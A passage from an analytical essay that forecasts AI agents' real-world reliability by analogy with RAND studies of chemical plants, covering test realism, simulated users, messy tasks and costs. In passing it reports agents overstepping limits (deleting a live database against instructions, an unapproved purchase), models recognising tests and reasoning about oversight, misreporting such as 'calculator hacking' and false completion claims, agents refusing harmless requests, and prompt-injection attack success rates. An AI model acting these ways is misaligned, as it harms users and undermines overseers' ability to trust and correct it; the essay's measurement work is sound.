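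Accident reports are less useful. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. Both incidents show that serious failures happen in deployment, but accident reports don't include the number of successful attempts, so nobody can tell from them whether such failures are more common at new stages.

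For new integrations, the evidence from chemical plants was mixed. One of Zhao's experiments suggests that merely combining tasks can reduce accuracy. Qwen3-8B solved 24 unrelated sums correctly in 99.9% of runs. When the prompt contained 48 sums, it got the first 24 right about four percentage points less often, although no sum depended on another. However, this drop came from doing more at once, not from combining things for the first time.

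Splitting a task among several agents adds handoffs that could fail. If ten agents each handle one stage of the warranty claim, they need nine handoffs. Even if each handoff works 99% of the time, about 9% of claims will go wrong at a handoff. But each agent has a shorter task, and Zhao's restart experiment suggests this could reduce errors if someone checks the intermediate results. If nobody does, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's starting point. Tests of single agents cannot show which effect is larger.

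New integrations might well affect agents' reliability, since two systems that are each reliable alone can use different product codes or date formats. But there is not enough evidence to give new integrations a weight, so a forecaster should leave them out of the calculation for now.

The evidence that length reduces reliability is much stronger than the evidence that new stages do. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks in METR's tests, and Zhao's experiments show that lengthening a task can make its early steps less reliable. The extra failure rate at new stages remains a conjecture. It is plausible because developers cannot prepare an agent for problems they have not yet seen, but the 90% in the warranty example is invented. To measure the real rate, a developer would have to record the result of every stage in deployment and compare new stages with proven ones of similar length.

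## Test conditions and operating conditions

An agent can also lose reliability at stages that other agents handle well if its developer tested those stages under unrealistic conditions. The closest measure in the RAND study is the share of heat and mass balances known from operating plants, which raised output by up to 33 points in the study's equation.

The counterpart for an agent is the share of its test conditions that come from real operation. Test conditions include the test cases, the responses of databases and other software, and the behaviour of users.

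### Scoring a customer-service agent

Suppose the developer of the ten-stage warranty agent tests it on last year's real claims, using copies of the shop's databases. The shop did not keep customers' photographs, so staff photographed some broken machines instead. Dummy programs stand in for the booking and payment systems, and a language model plays the customer. Each stage's score is the share of its conditions that are real, and a dash marks a condition that the stage does not involve.

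| Stage | Test cases | System responses | User behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the message | Real | – | – | 100% |
| 2. Confirm identity | Real | Real | Simulated | 67% |
| 3. Find the order | Real | Real | – | 100% |
| 4. Check warranty terms | Real | Real | – | 100% |
| 5. Judge the damage | Staged | – | Simulated | 0% |
| 6. Identify the failed part | Staged | – | Simulated | 0% |
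| 7. Check stock | Staged | Real | – | 50% |
| 8. Book a repair visit | Staged | Simulated | Simulated | 0% |
| 9. Refund delivery | Real | Simulated | – | 50% |
| 10. Write and close | Staged | – | Simulated | 0% |
| **Average** | | | | **47%** |

The equal weights are arbitrary, and a developer with good records might count only the conditions that affect success. The table is still useful because it shows that stages 5 to 10 all score 50% or less, which a single label such as "tested on real claims" would hide.

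This score can differ from the count of new stages. For example, no agent has judged washing-machine damage in deployment, but the shop's employees have done it for years, so a shop that kept its photographs could test that stage on real cases. A pioneer plant has no comparable employees. The employees' records may still differ from what an agent would receive, because customers may write differently to an agent than to a person.

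### Why an early unknown spreads

Merrow and colleagues suspected that the balances mattered because a new step near the start of a plant leaves all the later flows uncertain. An early change can also affect later stages in the warranty agent's score. If staff invented the customers as well, no message would concern a real purchase, so the cases at stages 1 to 4 and stage 9 would become artificial and the average would fall from 47% to 18%. A change confined to stage 10 could move the average by at most 10 points.

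The harm spreads in a similar way. Suppose the invented test messages always name the right model of washing machine, but one in ten real customers names the wrong one. An agent that relies on the message will look up the wrong warranty terms, choose from the wrong parts list, check stock for the wrong part and send a contractor with it. Each of these stages works as it did in the test, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

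Software can stop such an error more easily than a plant can. If the agent takes the model number from the shop's order record, the later stages get the right number whatever the customer wrote. A developer with few real cases should therefore use them on the early stages and on any later stage that has no independent record to check against.

The IPA data offer some support for the idea that the location of a change matters in plants. Merrow reports that existing plants supply a median of 91% of the balances when a project makes only minor changes, meaning ones that are outside the core of the process or easy to reverse. For major changes the figure is below 65%, although the typical number of new steps rises only from one to two.

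### Clean inputs in pilots

A pilot plant with realistic equipment can still give misleading results if its raw materials are purer than those the commercial plant will receive. Merrow lists the use of laboratory-grade or simulated raw materials in pilot plants among the old mistakes that companies are now repeating.

One company's chemistry for recycling a type of plastic worked very well on simulated waste in the laboratory, so the company skipped the pilot and began the commercial project. It then found that real waste plastic contains cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum. The process could not handle one of the contaminants, and the company had to stop and build a pilot plant.

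Another team planned to make aviation fuel from a range of biological materials, but ran its laboratory reactor only on laboratory-grade samples. The team knew that real supplies could contain substances that would disable a catalyst, but it could not list them all, so it added more catalyst and a second reactor. Well into detailed engineering, the team found that it could not complete the heat and mass balances, and it paused the project indefinitely. A developer takes a similar risk by adding retries and extra checks to an agent without first reading what real customers send.

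These are two anecdotes from a consultant, and Merrow does not estimate how much output a plant loses when its pilot ran on clean material. The data on agents are better because researchers can run the same agent in artificial and realistic conditions and compare the results.

### Replica websites and live ones

Researchers often test web agents on copies of websites, because a copy stays the same from one run to the next. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 such copies, built by coding agents and checked by volunteers. It also compares four agents' WebVoyager benchmark scores on copies of 15 popular sites with their scores on the live sites.

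| Agent | Replica sites | Live sites | Difference | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74.7% | 55.9% | 18.8 points | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.8% | 52.6% | 10.2 points | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 points | 1.4 |
| Orchard-4B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 4.4 points | 1.2 |

All four agents did worse on live sites than on the replicas, but their ranking stayed the same. Tests on the replicas therefore showed which agent was best but understated how often it would fail on live sites.

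Part of the difference probably comes from faults in the live test. *WebHarbor* reports that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date because the sites had changed. If those tasks were impossible and counted as failures, GPT-5.1's replica score would fall to about 58%, close to its live score. The same calculation gives Orchard-4B only 61%, far below its live score of 74%, so the live tests may not have treated outdated tasks in the same way. At least one of the live scores also matches a figure that *WebHarbor* credits to an earlier paper.

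In the WebHarbor team's trials, bot detection blocked about 38% of tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on more than 100 live sites. The team's own small agent scored 70.4% with blocked runs excluded, but would score about 44% if they counted as failures. The lower figure applies to a customer who wants the agent to shop on other companies' sites, while a company whose agent works only on its own site can ignore the blocks.

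A test that uses live sites can still be unrepresentative. GPT-5 scored 90.6% on WebVoyager and 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web, though both use live sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, criticised WebVoyager for covering only 15 sites. The choice of sites and tasks can evidently matter more than whether the sites are live or copies.

In another comparison, stronger agents' success rates fell more on real sites, though the live tasks differed from the simulated ones. In *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 48.3% of tasks on simulated sites and 31.4% of 70 tasks on real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 36.8% to 24.3%. GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 5.7%, a difference of only one or two tasks.

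Real sites are hardest to use in tests when the task has consequences, such as placing an order. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by letting agents work on 144 live sites and blocking only the final request that would submit the order or application. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Anti-bot systems stopped many runs, and some agents refused harmless requests or quit before the last step. The models scored far higher on older simulated benchmarks, but those used different tasks, so the difference does not measure the reliability gap. The method is more useful than the comparison because developers can see how real sites respond at every stage except the last.

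Replicas may still capture most of what an agent needs to learn. In the WebHarbor study, a small model trained entirely on replicas scored 81.2% on live WebVoyager tasks, while a model with the same starting point but trained on 704 live sites scored 74.1%. Artificial conditions can therefore be good for training even when they inflate test scores.

These comparisons leave out the newest models. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of WebHarbor's own test tasks when graded by a script and 95% when graded by an AI judge, but *WebHarbor* reports no live score for it.

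The equivalent experiment for code would give the same agents matched tasks from public and private projects. The private benchmark from Specific Labs did not do this.

### Simulated and human customers

Benchmarks for customer service usually have a language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

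The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Its failure rate with people was about 1.6 times its failure rate with the highest-scoring simulator. The agent scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It scored lower with four models specially trained to imitate users, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

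Simulated customers were easier for the agent to serve than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent seldom had to ask for them, and they complained less when something went wrong. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to act more like the people in their study, it resembled them less overall.

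*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. The study used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how many times the agent (GPT-4o) had succeeded in five simulated runs. With American participants instead of the simulator, the agent succeeded on 31% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but on only 39% of attempts at tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

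Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks comes from the study's design, because the agent would do better on any repeat of a task it had failed five times partly through bad luck. The errors also largely cancelled out in the average. The six simulated levels average 50% by design, and the agent averaged 45.2% with Americans, about five points lower. A company with mostly easy or mostly hard cases could see a much larger error in either direction.

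The gap also depended on the speaker's dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly its average with simulated users, but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single correction for real users would therefore be wrong for both groups.

Even these experiments differ from deployment, since the participants were acting out a stranger's problem. The results also may not apply to other kinds of work. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people who were asked to tell real users from simulated ones in coding sessions mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is encouraging for the use of simulated programmers, but an agent's success rate could still differ between real and simulated users who look alike to an observer.

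### Forecasts from records of real use

A company with an existing product can test a new model on messages its users have written. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this to forecast misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tools. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then estimated how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations.

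The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, though it had updated the method after the model's release.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. The forecast rates were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and observed 35.2, a 21-fold error.

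The team traced most of its largest errors to the test software by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in GPT-5.4's own conversations. This kept the users' messages exactly right, so only the environment could differ. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Real cases were not enough when the system responses were unrealistic, which is a good reason to score cases and system responses separately.

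A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. A firm replacing one agent with a similar one should therefore start its forecast from the old agent's failure rate in deployment.

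Older public records are much less useful for predicting agents' failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* using public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of about three, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a job is finished. Short chats with old models contain little of the tool use that produces these failures.

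Williams and colleagues also tried to make simulated tool responses more realistic, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When an AI judge compared a simulated session with a real one, it at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

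None of this work forecast whether an agent would complete its task, which is harder to predict because success depends on the whole job. Once a new agent asks the customer a different question than the old agent did, the record no longer shows how the customer would have replied.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

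A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it had recognized a test.

| Sign in the model's reasoning | Tests of honesty and rule-breaking | Tests of ability | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it is in a test of its conduct | 1.2% to 26.8% | None detected | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how someone will oversee or judge it | 62% to 76% | As low as 0.84% | 0.12% |

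When the test used real conversations, all the measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Realistic test data therefore improves the mix of cases and also makes the agent less likely to recognize that it is being tested.

These figures measure how often a model recognises a test, but not how much recognition changes its success rate. The distortion in its score is the share of test runs it recognises multiplied by the change in success rate that recognition causes. For example, if an agent recognised a quarter of its tests and this raised its success rate in those runs by eight percentage points, its overall score would be two points too high. Nobody has published a good estimate of that change for ordinary work. It could even be negative if a model takes less care when it treats the customer as fictional.

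### Does realistic test data predict the gap?

Testing an agent on realistic data gives a better estimate of its reliability in deployment but does not directly improve the agent. Suppose an agent scores 95% on clean cases, 85% on a sample of real records and 84% in deployment. Switching from the clean cases to the real records reduces the gap between test and deployment from 11 points to one, but customers get the same service unless the developer studies the extra failures and fixes them. Better knowledge of a plant's balances, by contrast, leads directly to a better plant, because engineers use it to buy equipment of the right size.

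The share of real test conditions is therefore mainly an aid to measurement, though it can also serve as a warning when a buyer has only the supplier's score. In the comparisons with live sites and human customers, artificial conditions usually raised the score, often by 4 to 19 points. But the size of the error varied widely between agents, simulators lowered the score on the hardest tasks, and a change of research field barely affected the leading agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested. The forecast for an agent tested on 20% real conditions should therefore have a wider range than the forecast for one tested on 80%, and probably a lower central estimate, but there is no basis yet for subtracting a fixed number of points for each percentage point of real conditions missing from the test.

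## Varied, untidy and hostile inputs

Some work may be hard for an agent to do reliably even if its developer tests it realistically. Chemical plants had similar trouble handling solids. In the RAND study, plants that handled solids averaged 49% of design capacity, against 84% for the rest, and the other factors in the equation explained only about half of the difference.

### Why solids are difficult

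Ore from one end of a mine can be harder or wetter than ore from the other, whereas batches of a pure liquid behave much alike. Solids also erode the equipment that carries them. Small tests can be misleading because a small crusher may produce a completely different mixture of particle sizes from a commercial one, according to Merrow. A pilot plant may have to be at least a tenth of full size to give accurate data, and computer simulations are less useful for solids than for liquids and gases. In Merrow's records, plants that processed mixed solids and had three or more new steps took over a year on average to reach steady operation.

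Wear makes a plant harder to run, whereas variation and poor scaling make the pilot less useful for predicting how the plant will perform. This distinction matters for agents because difficulty alone does not create a reliability gap.

Variety can create a gap even if the test cases are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose an agent processes invoices, 60% of which have standard layouts. It succeeds on 98% of those and 70% of the rest. A test on 100 real invoices gives an accurate score of about 87%. The developer then fixes the agent for every layout in the test, runs the same test again and gets 98%.

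If the unusual invoices come in only four equally common layouts, the test almost certainly included all four, and the agent will also succeed 98% of the time in deployment. If they come in 400 layouts, the test included only about 38 of them, and the agent's success rate in deployment is about 88%, ten points lower than in the test. A test on fresh invoices would reveal the problem, but the developer would still have more than 360 layouts to fix.

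### Properties that might make work difficult for agents

Five properties of a job could have a similar effect to solids in a plant. The examples come from the warranty claims for washing machines.

| Property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | The request leaves open what would count as success | A customer describes a broken machine but does not ask for anything |
| Changing surroundings | Relevant facts can change while the agent works | Another customer books the last repair visit |
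| Irreversible actions | The agent can make mistakes that nobody can easily undo | A refund goes to the wrong person |
| Varied file types | The agent has to combine or produce several kinds of file | The customer sends a video, a photograph and a scanned receipt |
| Conflicting aims | The people involved want different outcomes | The customer wants a new machine, but the manufacturer will pay only for a repair |

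A demonstration can leave out conditions that an agent will face in deployment. For example, developers often replace the payment system with a dummy, so an agent that refunds the wrong person can notice the error and correct it. In deployment, real money is harder to get back, so the agent is less able to repair the same mistake.

### METR's messiness ratings

In their 2025 study of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features that distinguish real work from typical benchmarks. The features included irreversible mistakes, changing surroundings, limited resources, real-time coordination, unstated scoring rules and novel situations.

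After controlling for how long a task took people, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success rate that length left unexplained. If an agent's test tasks scored 3 for messiness and its real work scored 5, this result would suggest a drop of about 16 percentage points in its success rate.

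But the relationship cannot continue across the whole scale. METR's tasks averaged only 3.2 points out of 16 and none scored above 8, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Going from 3 points to 12 would lower the success rate by 72 percentage points, which is more than many agents' success rate at 3 points.

The score also weights all features equally, so it does not show which features cause the difficulty. One feature is a novel situation, so a forecaster who already counts new steps should leave that feature out to avoid counting novelty twice.

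METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, but their success rates on these tasks had improved at a similar pace to those on tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. *Key Findings*, a summary of the Princeton reliability tests, reports moderate gains in reliability in highly structured settings but hardly any on open-ended tasks, even for the latest models tested. The two results do not directly conflict, because METR tracked success rates, which the Princeton index leaves out. The Princeton comparison also depends on only two benchmarks, which differ in more than structure.

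### Single tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks that compare agents' work with professionals' give very different impressions of what agents can do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) consists of self-contained tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The agent gets its instructions and any reference files at the start. Experts compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

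The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and audio production. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and has to deliver everything the client ordered. Human evaluators compare its work with a professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They involve 72 file types, as 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

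| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A self-contained task | A whole commissioned project |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| A success is | Work at least as good as the professional's | Work at least as good as the professional's |
| Best score at release in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Score of GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |

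Newer models have done much better on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of 240 projects, so the plausible range for its score is about 12% to 21%. Its earlier score, in July 2026, was 16.1%, but 新智元 explains that American export controls had interrupted that test after 218 projects.

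Better models account for only part of the improvement. The three newer agents worked in stronger scaffolds, and a separate critic reviewed their drafts and sent them back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50.

One architecture project shows how varied files can hide a failure. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A grader had to open the 3D file to see the model's flaws.

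This makes automatic grading unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human decisions on older models. On newer models, it ranked the agents in roughly the right order but overstated their success rates, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%. A company that relied on such a judge could think its agent was two to three times as successful as it was.

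The agents' success rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased, whereas METR found a clear fall on software tasks. This resembles RAND's finding that a plant's material, but not its size, affected its output. But the agents succeeded on so few freelance projects that a modest effect of length could have gone undetected.

Having to use several programs does not fully explain the failures either. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours and require agents to work across office applications. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on these tasks. Agents may find well-specified office documents much easier than drawings, animation and 3D models, although the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of file type.

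The 68-point difference between GPT-5.2's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is not a reliability gap, because the benchmarks contain different jobs and neither measures deployment.

### Open-ended work at Epoch AI

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in the October round of tests on its own staff's work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples, as Hong and colleagues found. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

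None of the models in Hong's November test met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

These results suggest that unclear goals are one of the main difficulties for agents. But they come from a small set of tasks at one research group, and the tasks with unclear goals may also have been harder in other ways. The pattern could be very different in another setting, such as an insurance company.

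### Hostile users

Hostile users differ from untidy inputs because they can learn how to make an agent fail. If a dirty load of plastic stops a recycling plant, the next load will not be dirtier as a result, but a fraudster who gets an undeserved refund is likely to try again and may tell other people. The number of failures therefore depends partly on how much someone can gain by causing them.

Adversarial instructions are text that someone places where an agent will read it, to make the agent act against the wishes of its user or owner. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), GPT-4o completed 69% of ordinary tasks under normal conditions, but only about 50% when the material it read contained adversarial instructions. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of this drop is a poor guide to current agents.

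Attackers can make the problem worse by trying repeatedly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. Over 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3%, succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and an 82% chance in 50. Real attackers could do better by learning from their failures, though some agents are much harder to attack than others.

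A defence can also perform far worse against attackers who adapt to it than it did in its original tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks designed to overcome each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero.

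Hostile inputs may have little effect on an agent's overall reliability. If one task in 200 contains a hostile input and the agent fails on half of those tasks, its success rate falls by at most a quarter of a percentage point. But these could be its most damaging failures, and the share of hostile tasks may grow once people discover that they can profit from attacks.

### A yes-or-no category or a graded score

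A yes-or-no category worked for solids partly because engineers could easily tell whether a plant's main material was solid long before construction. In the RAND study, Merrow and colleagues also had engineers rate the difficulty of handling solids from 0 to 5, but this more detailed measure added little. Its correlation with output was −0.55, compared with −0.52 for the category. The category looked too crude only in the larger IPA sample, where plants did worse with mixed solids than with uniform ones.

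The same approach would not work well for agents. Almost every real job has at least one of the five properties, so a single "untidy" category would include most jobs a company might give an agent. It would probably include many tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, even though scores on the two differ enormously.

METR's results show that even a simple count of features can help predict success, and a graded score should be more useful. A forecaster could score each property 0 if absent, 1 if it affects some cases and 2 if it affects most. The demonstration and the deployment need separate scores, because untidiness present in both does not create a gap.

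| Property | Demonstration of the warranty agent | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | 1 (real customers' messages) | 1 |
| Changing surroundings | 0 (fixed copies of databases) | 1 |
| Irreversible actions | 0 (dummy payments and bookings) | 2 |
| Varied file types | 0 (staff photographs only) | 1 |
| Conflicting aims | 0 (cooperative simulated customers) | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **6** |

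The five-point difference suggests that the demonstration left out much of what makes the job difficult. Forecasters cannot yet convert it into a loss of reliability, because METR's estimate of 8 percentage points per feature comes from a different scale and older models. The score also overlaps with the share of real test conditions, since replacing a dummy payment system with a real one would improve both. An analysis of deployment records might show that forecasters need only one of the two measures.

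For hostility, it is more practical to ask separately whether anyone who can influence what the agent reads can profit from its mistakes. If so, a forecast based on ordinary cases applies only to honest use, and the developer also needs an estimate from testers who can change their attacks after seeing how the agent responds.

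## Cost estimates and the cost of a usable result

A company pays for an agent's failed attempts as well as its successful ones, and for people to tell them apart, so a buyer who overestimates an agent's reliability will usually underestimate its cost. Owners of chemical plants also underestimated costs. RAND analysed the plants' budgets and output separately, and found that the facts that predicted budget errors were partly different from those that predicted errors in output.

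### How far the early estimates fell short

A company estimates the cost of building a plant several times, from a rough figure during research to a detailed one when engineering is nearly complete. Merrow and colleagues had 106 usable estimates for 40 of the plants they studied. For each, they calculated the cost growth ratio, the estimated cost divided by the actual cost. A ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice the estimate.

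| Time of the estimate | Number of estimates | Average ratio | Standard deviation | Margin of error the industry assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 7 | 0.49 | 0.23 | ±40% |
| Before the end of project definition | 18 | 0.62 | 0.23 | ±30% |
| End of project definition | 30 | 0.78 | 0.15 | ±20% |
| Engineering at least 30% complete | 27 | 0.83 | 0.12 | ±10% |
| Engineering nearly complete | 24 | 0.93 | 0.08 | ±5% |

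Estimators expected to be too high about as often as too low, but the average estimate was too low at every stage. Estimates ranged from less than a fifth of the actual cost to about 10% above it. The errors varied too much to be corrected by doubling every early estimate. Within one standard deviation of the average, plants cost 1.4 to 3.8 times their earliest estimates.

These ratios leave out causes that an estimator could not have foreseen, such as unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. When RAND included them, the average estimate fell 27% short of the final cost. Outside causes explained only about a quarter of that shortfall, though many people in the industry blamed them for their overruns. Regulations made plants more expensive in the 1970s, but estimators had mostly allowed for them.

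RAND also left out estimates that managers had rejected as too high and sent back to be reduced. Estimators usually complied by cutting the contingency (the allowance for unforeseen costs) and making more optimistic assumptions. The new figures were routinely further from the actual cost than the originals, so the industry's full record was probably somewhat worse than the table shows.

### The cost equation

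The equation that best fitted the 106 estimates was:

cost growth ratio = 1.12196 − 0.00297 × (new technology) − 0.02125 × (impurities) − 0.01137 × (complexity) + 0.00111 × (inclusiveness) − *d* × (project definition)

Here *d* is 0.06361 if the process is still in research and development, and 0.04011 if it has reached large-scale demonstration or commercial use. The table defines the variables and shows the equation applied to an early estimate for a hypothetical plant still in research.

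| Variable | Definition | Value | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | +1.122 |
| New technology | Percentage of the estimated cost that goes into technology no commercial plant has used | 50 | −0.149 |
| Impurities | Engineers' rating of trouble with impurities building up in the process, from 0 to 5 | 3 | −0.064 |
| Complexity | Number of linked steps in the plant | 6 | −0.068 |
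| Inclusiveness | Percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks and parts, and staff costs before opening | 33 | +0.037 |
| Project definition | Score from 2 (fully worked out) to 8 (not worked out at all) | 6 | −0.382 |
| **Predicted ratio** | | | **0.50** |

If the company's estimate is $100 million, it should expect to pay about $200 million. The equation's standard error is 0.083, so two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly $150 million to $300 million.

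The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio, and its prediction was within 10 percentage points of the actual ratio for 88 of the 106 estimates. As with the output equation, RAND measured this accuracy on the same data it used to build the equation. The 106 estimates are also weaker evidence than 106 independent cases would be, because several often came from the same plant.

These errors can lead a company to choose the wrong technology. Suppose it could instead build a plant that has six proven steps and no impurity problem, and that an equally rough estimate puts the cost at $150 million. The equation gives that estimate a ratio of 0.85, so the plant should cost about $176 million. The new technology will probably cost more than that, even though its estimate was a third lower. Some firms guarded against this by requiring projected after-tax returns of 25% to 40% a year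 for unproven technology. This corrects for some of the average bias, but not for the wide variation around it.

### What project definition adds

Project definition had a large effect on the accuracy of estimates, and companies could control much of how well a project was defined. RAND's score for project definition has two parts. The first rates engineering progress, from 1 for a completed design to 4 for a rough screening study. The second averages the ratings for four kinds of information about the site: the layout of the plant and its supporting units, soil and water conditions, environmental requirements, and health and safety requirements. Each kind gets 1 if the estimate is based on completed work, 2 for preliminary work, 3 for an assumption and 4 if the estimate leaves it out.

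Once the plant in the example is past the research stage, its predicted ratio of estimated to actual cost is 0.64 with a definition score of 6 and 0.80 with a score of 2. The actual cost would be about 1.6 times the estimate in the first case and 1.25 times in the second. Much of the improvement probably comes from a higher, more realistic estimate rather than a cheaper plant.

Merrow and colleagues gave several reasons why vaguely defined projects look cheap. Estimators leave out items that nobody has told them about. They may also assume an ideal site, which the researchers called "Anytown, U.S.A.", where the land is suitable and nothing unusual needs building. If designers have not chosen a piece of equipment, an optimistic estimator can assume a cheap one.

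The later IPA records suggest that companies still allow too little for these risks. Merrow measured each project's overrun against the estimate the company used to authorise it. Contingency rose with risk, but much less than overruns did.

| Change in the project | Extra cost growth | Extra contingency |
|---|---|---|
| One more new step | 3.1% | 0.3 points |
| One point worse on IPA's scale of project definition | 2.6% | Less than 0.3 points |
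| One more new integration | 2.7% | Not reported |
| Technology new to the company but not to the industry | 8% | Not reported |

Three more new steps would therefore add about 9% to the overrun but less than one point to the contingency. The effect of each new step also varies widely between industries. In oil refining, which rarely innovates, each one adds 11%.

Contingency stayed at 8% to 9% of the estimate for most projects, and reached only 11% for the most novel ones. Merrow blames the politics of setting a contingency, rather than project teams misunderstanding the risk. This seems plausible, since a large allowance can make a project look too expensive to approve. The manager of an agent project could be similarly tempted to leave out an awkward cost, such as the time people will spend checking the agent's work.

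### Cost per accepted result

RAND's cost equation covers building a plant but not operating it. For an agent, the closest equivalent to building is connecting it to the company's systems, but running it and checking its output may cost more. A company therefore needs to know the cost of each usable result.

Suppose each attempt costs *r* to run and *c* to check, and the checker accepts a share *a* of the results. If the company discards rejected work and has the agent try again, it needs an average of 1/*a* attempts for each accepted result. Some accepted results will still contain errors. If a share *e* of them do, and each such error costs *L*, then:

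cost per accepted result = (*r* + *c*) ÷ *a* + *e* × *L*

A supplier might report that an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds on 90% of test tasks, which works out to $2.22 per success. The buyer then finds that an employee who earns $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each result and accepts only 60% of the results. The cost per accepted result is now ($2 + $15) ÷ 0.6, or $28.33. If 2% of the accepted results contain an error that costs $200, it rises to $32.33.

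Most of the difference comes from checking, which the supplier's figure leaves out. Even if the buyer accepted 90% of results, $15 of checking would bring the cost of a usable result to $18.89. Cheaper models would not help this buyer much either, as the next table shows. The table leaves out the cost of missed errors.

| Change | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $28.33 |
| Halve the running cost | $26.67 |
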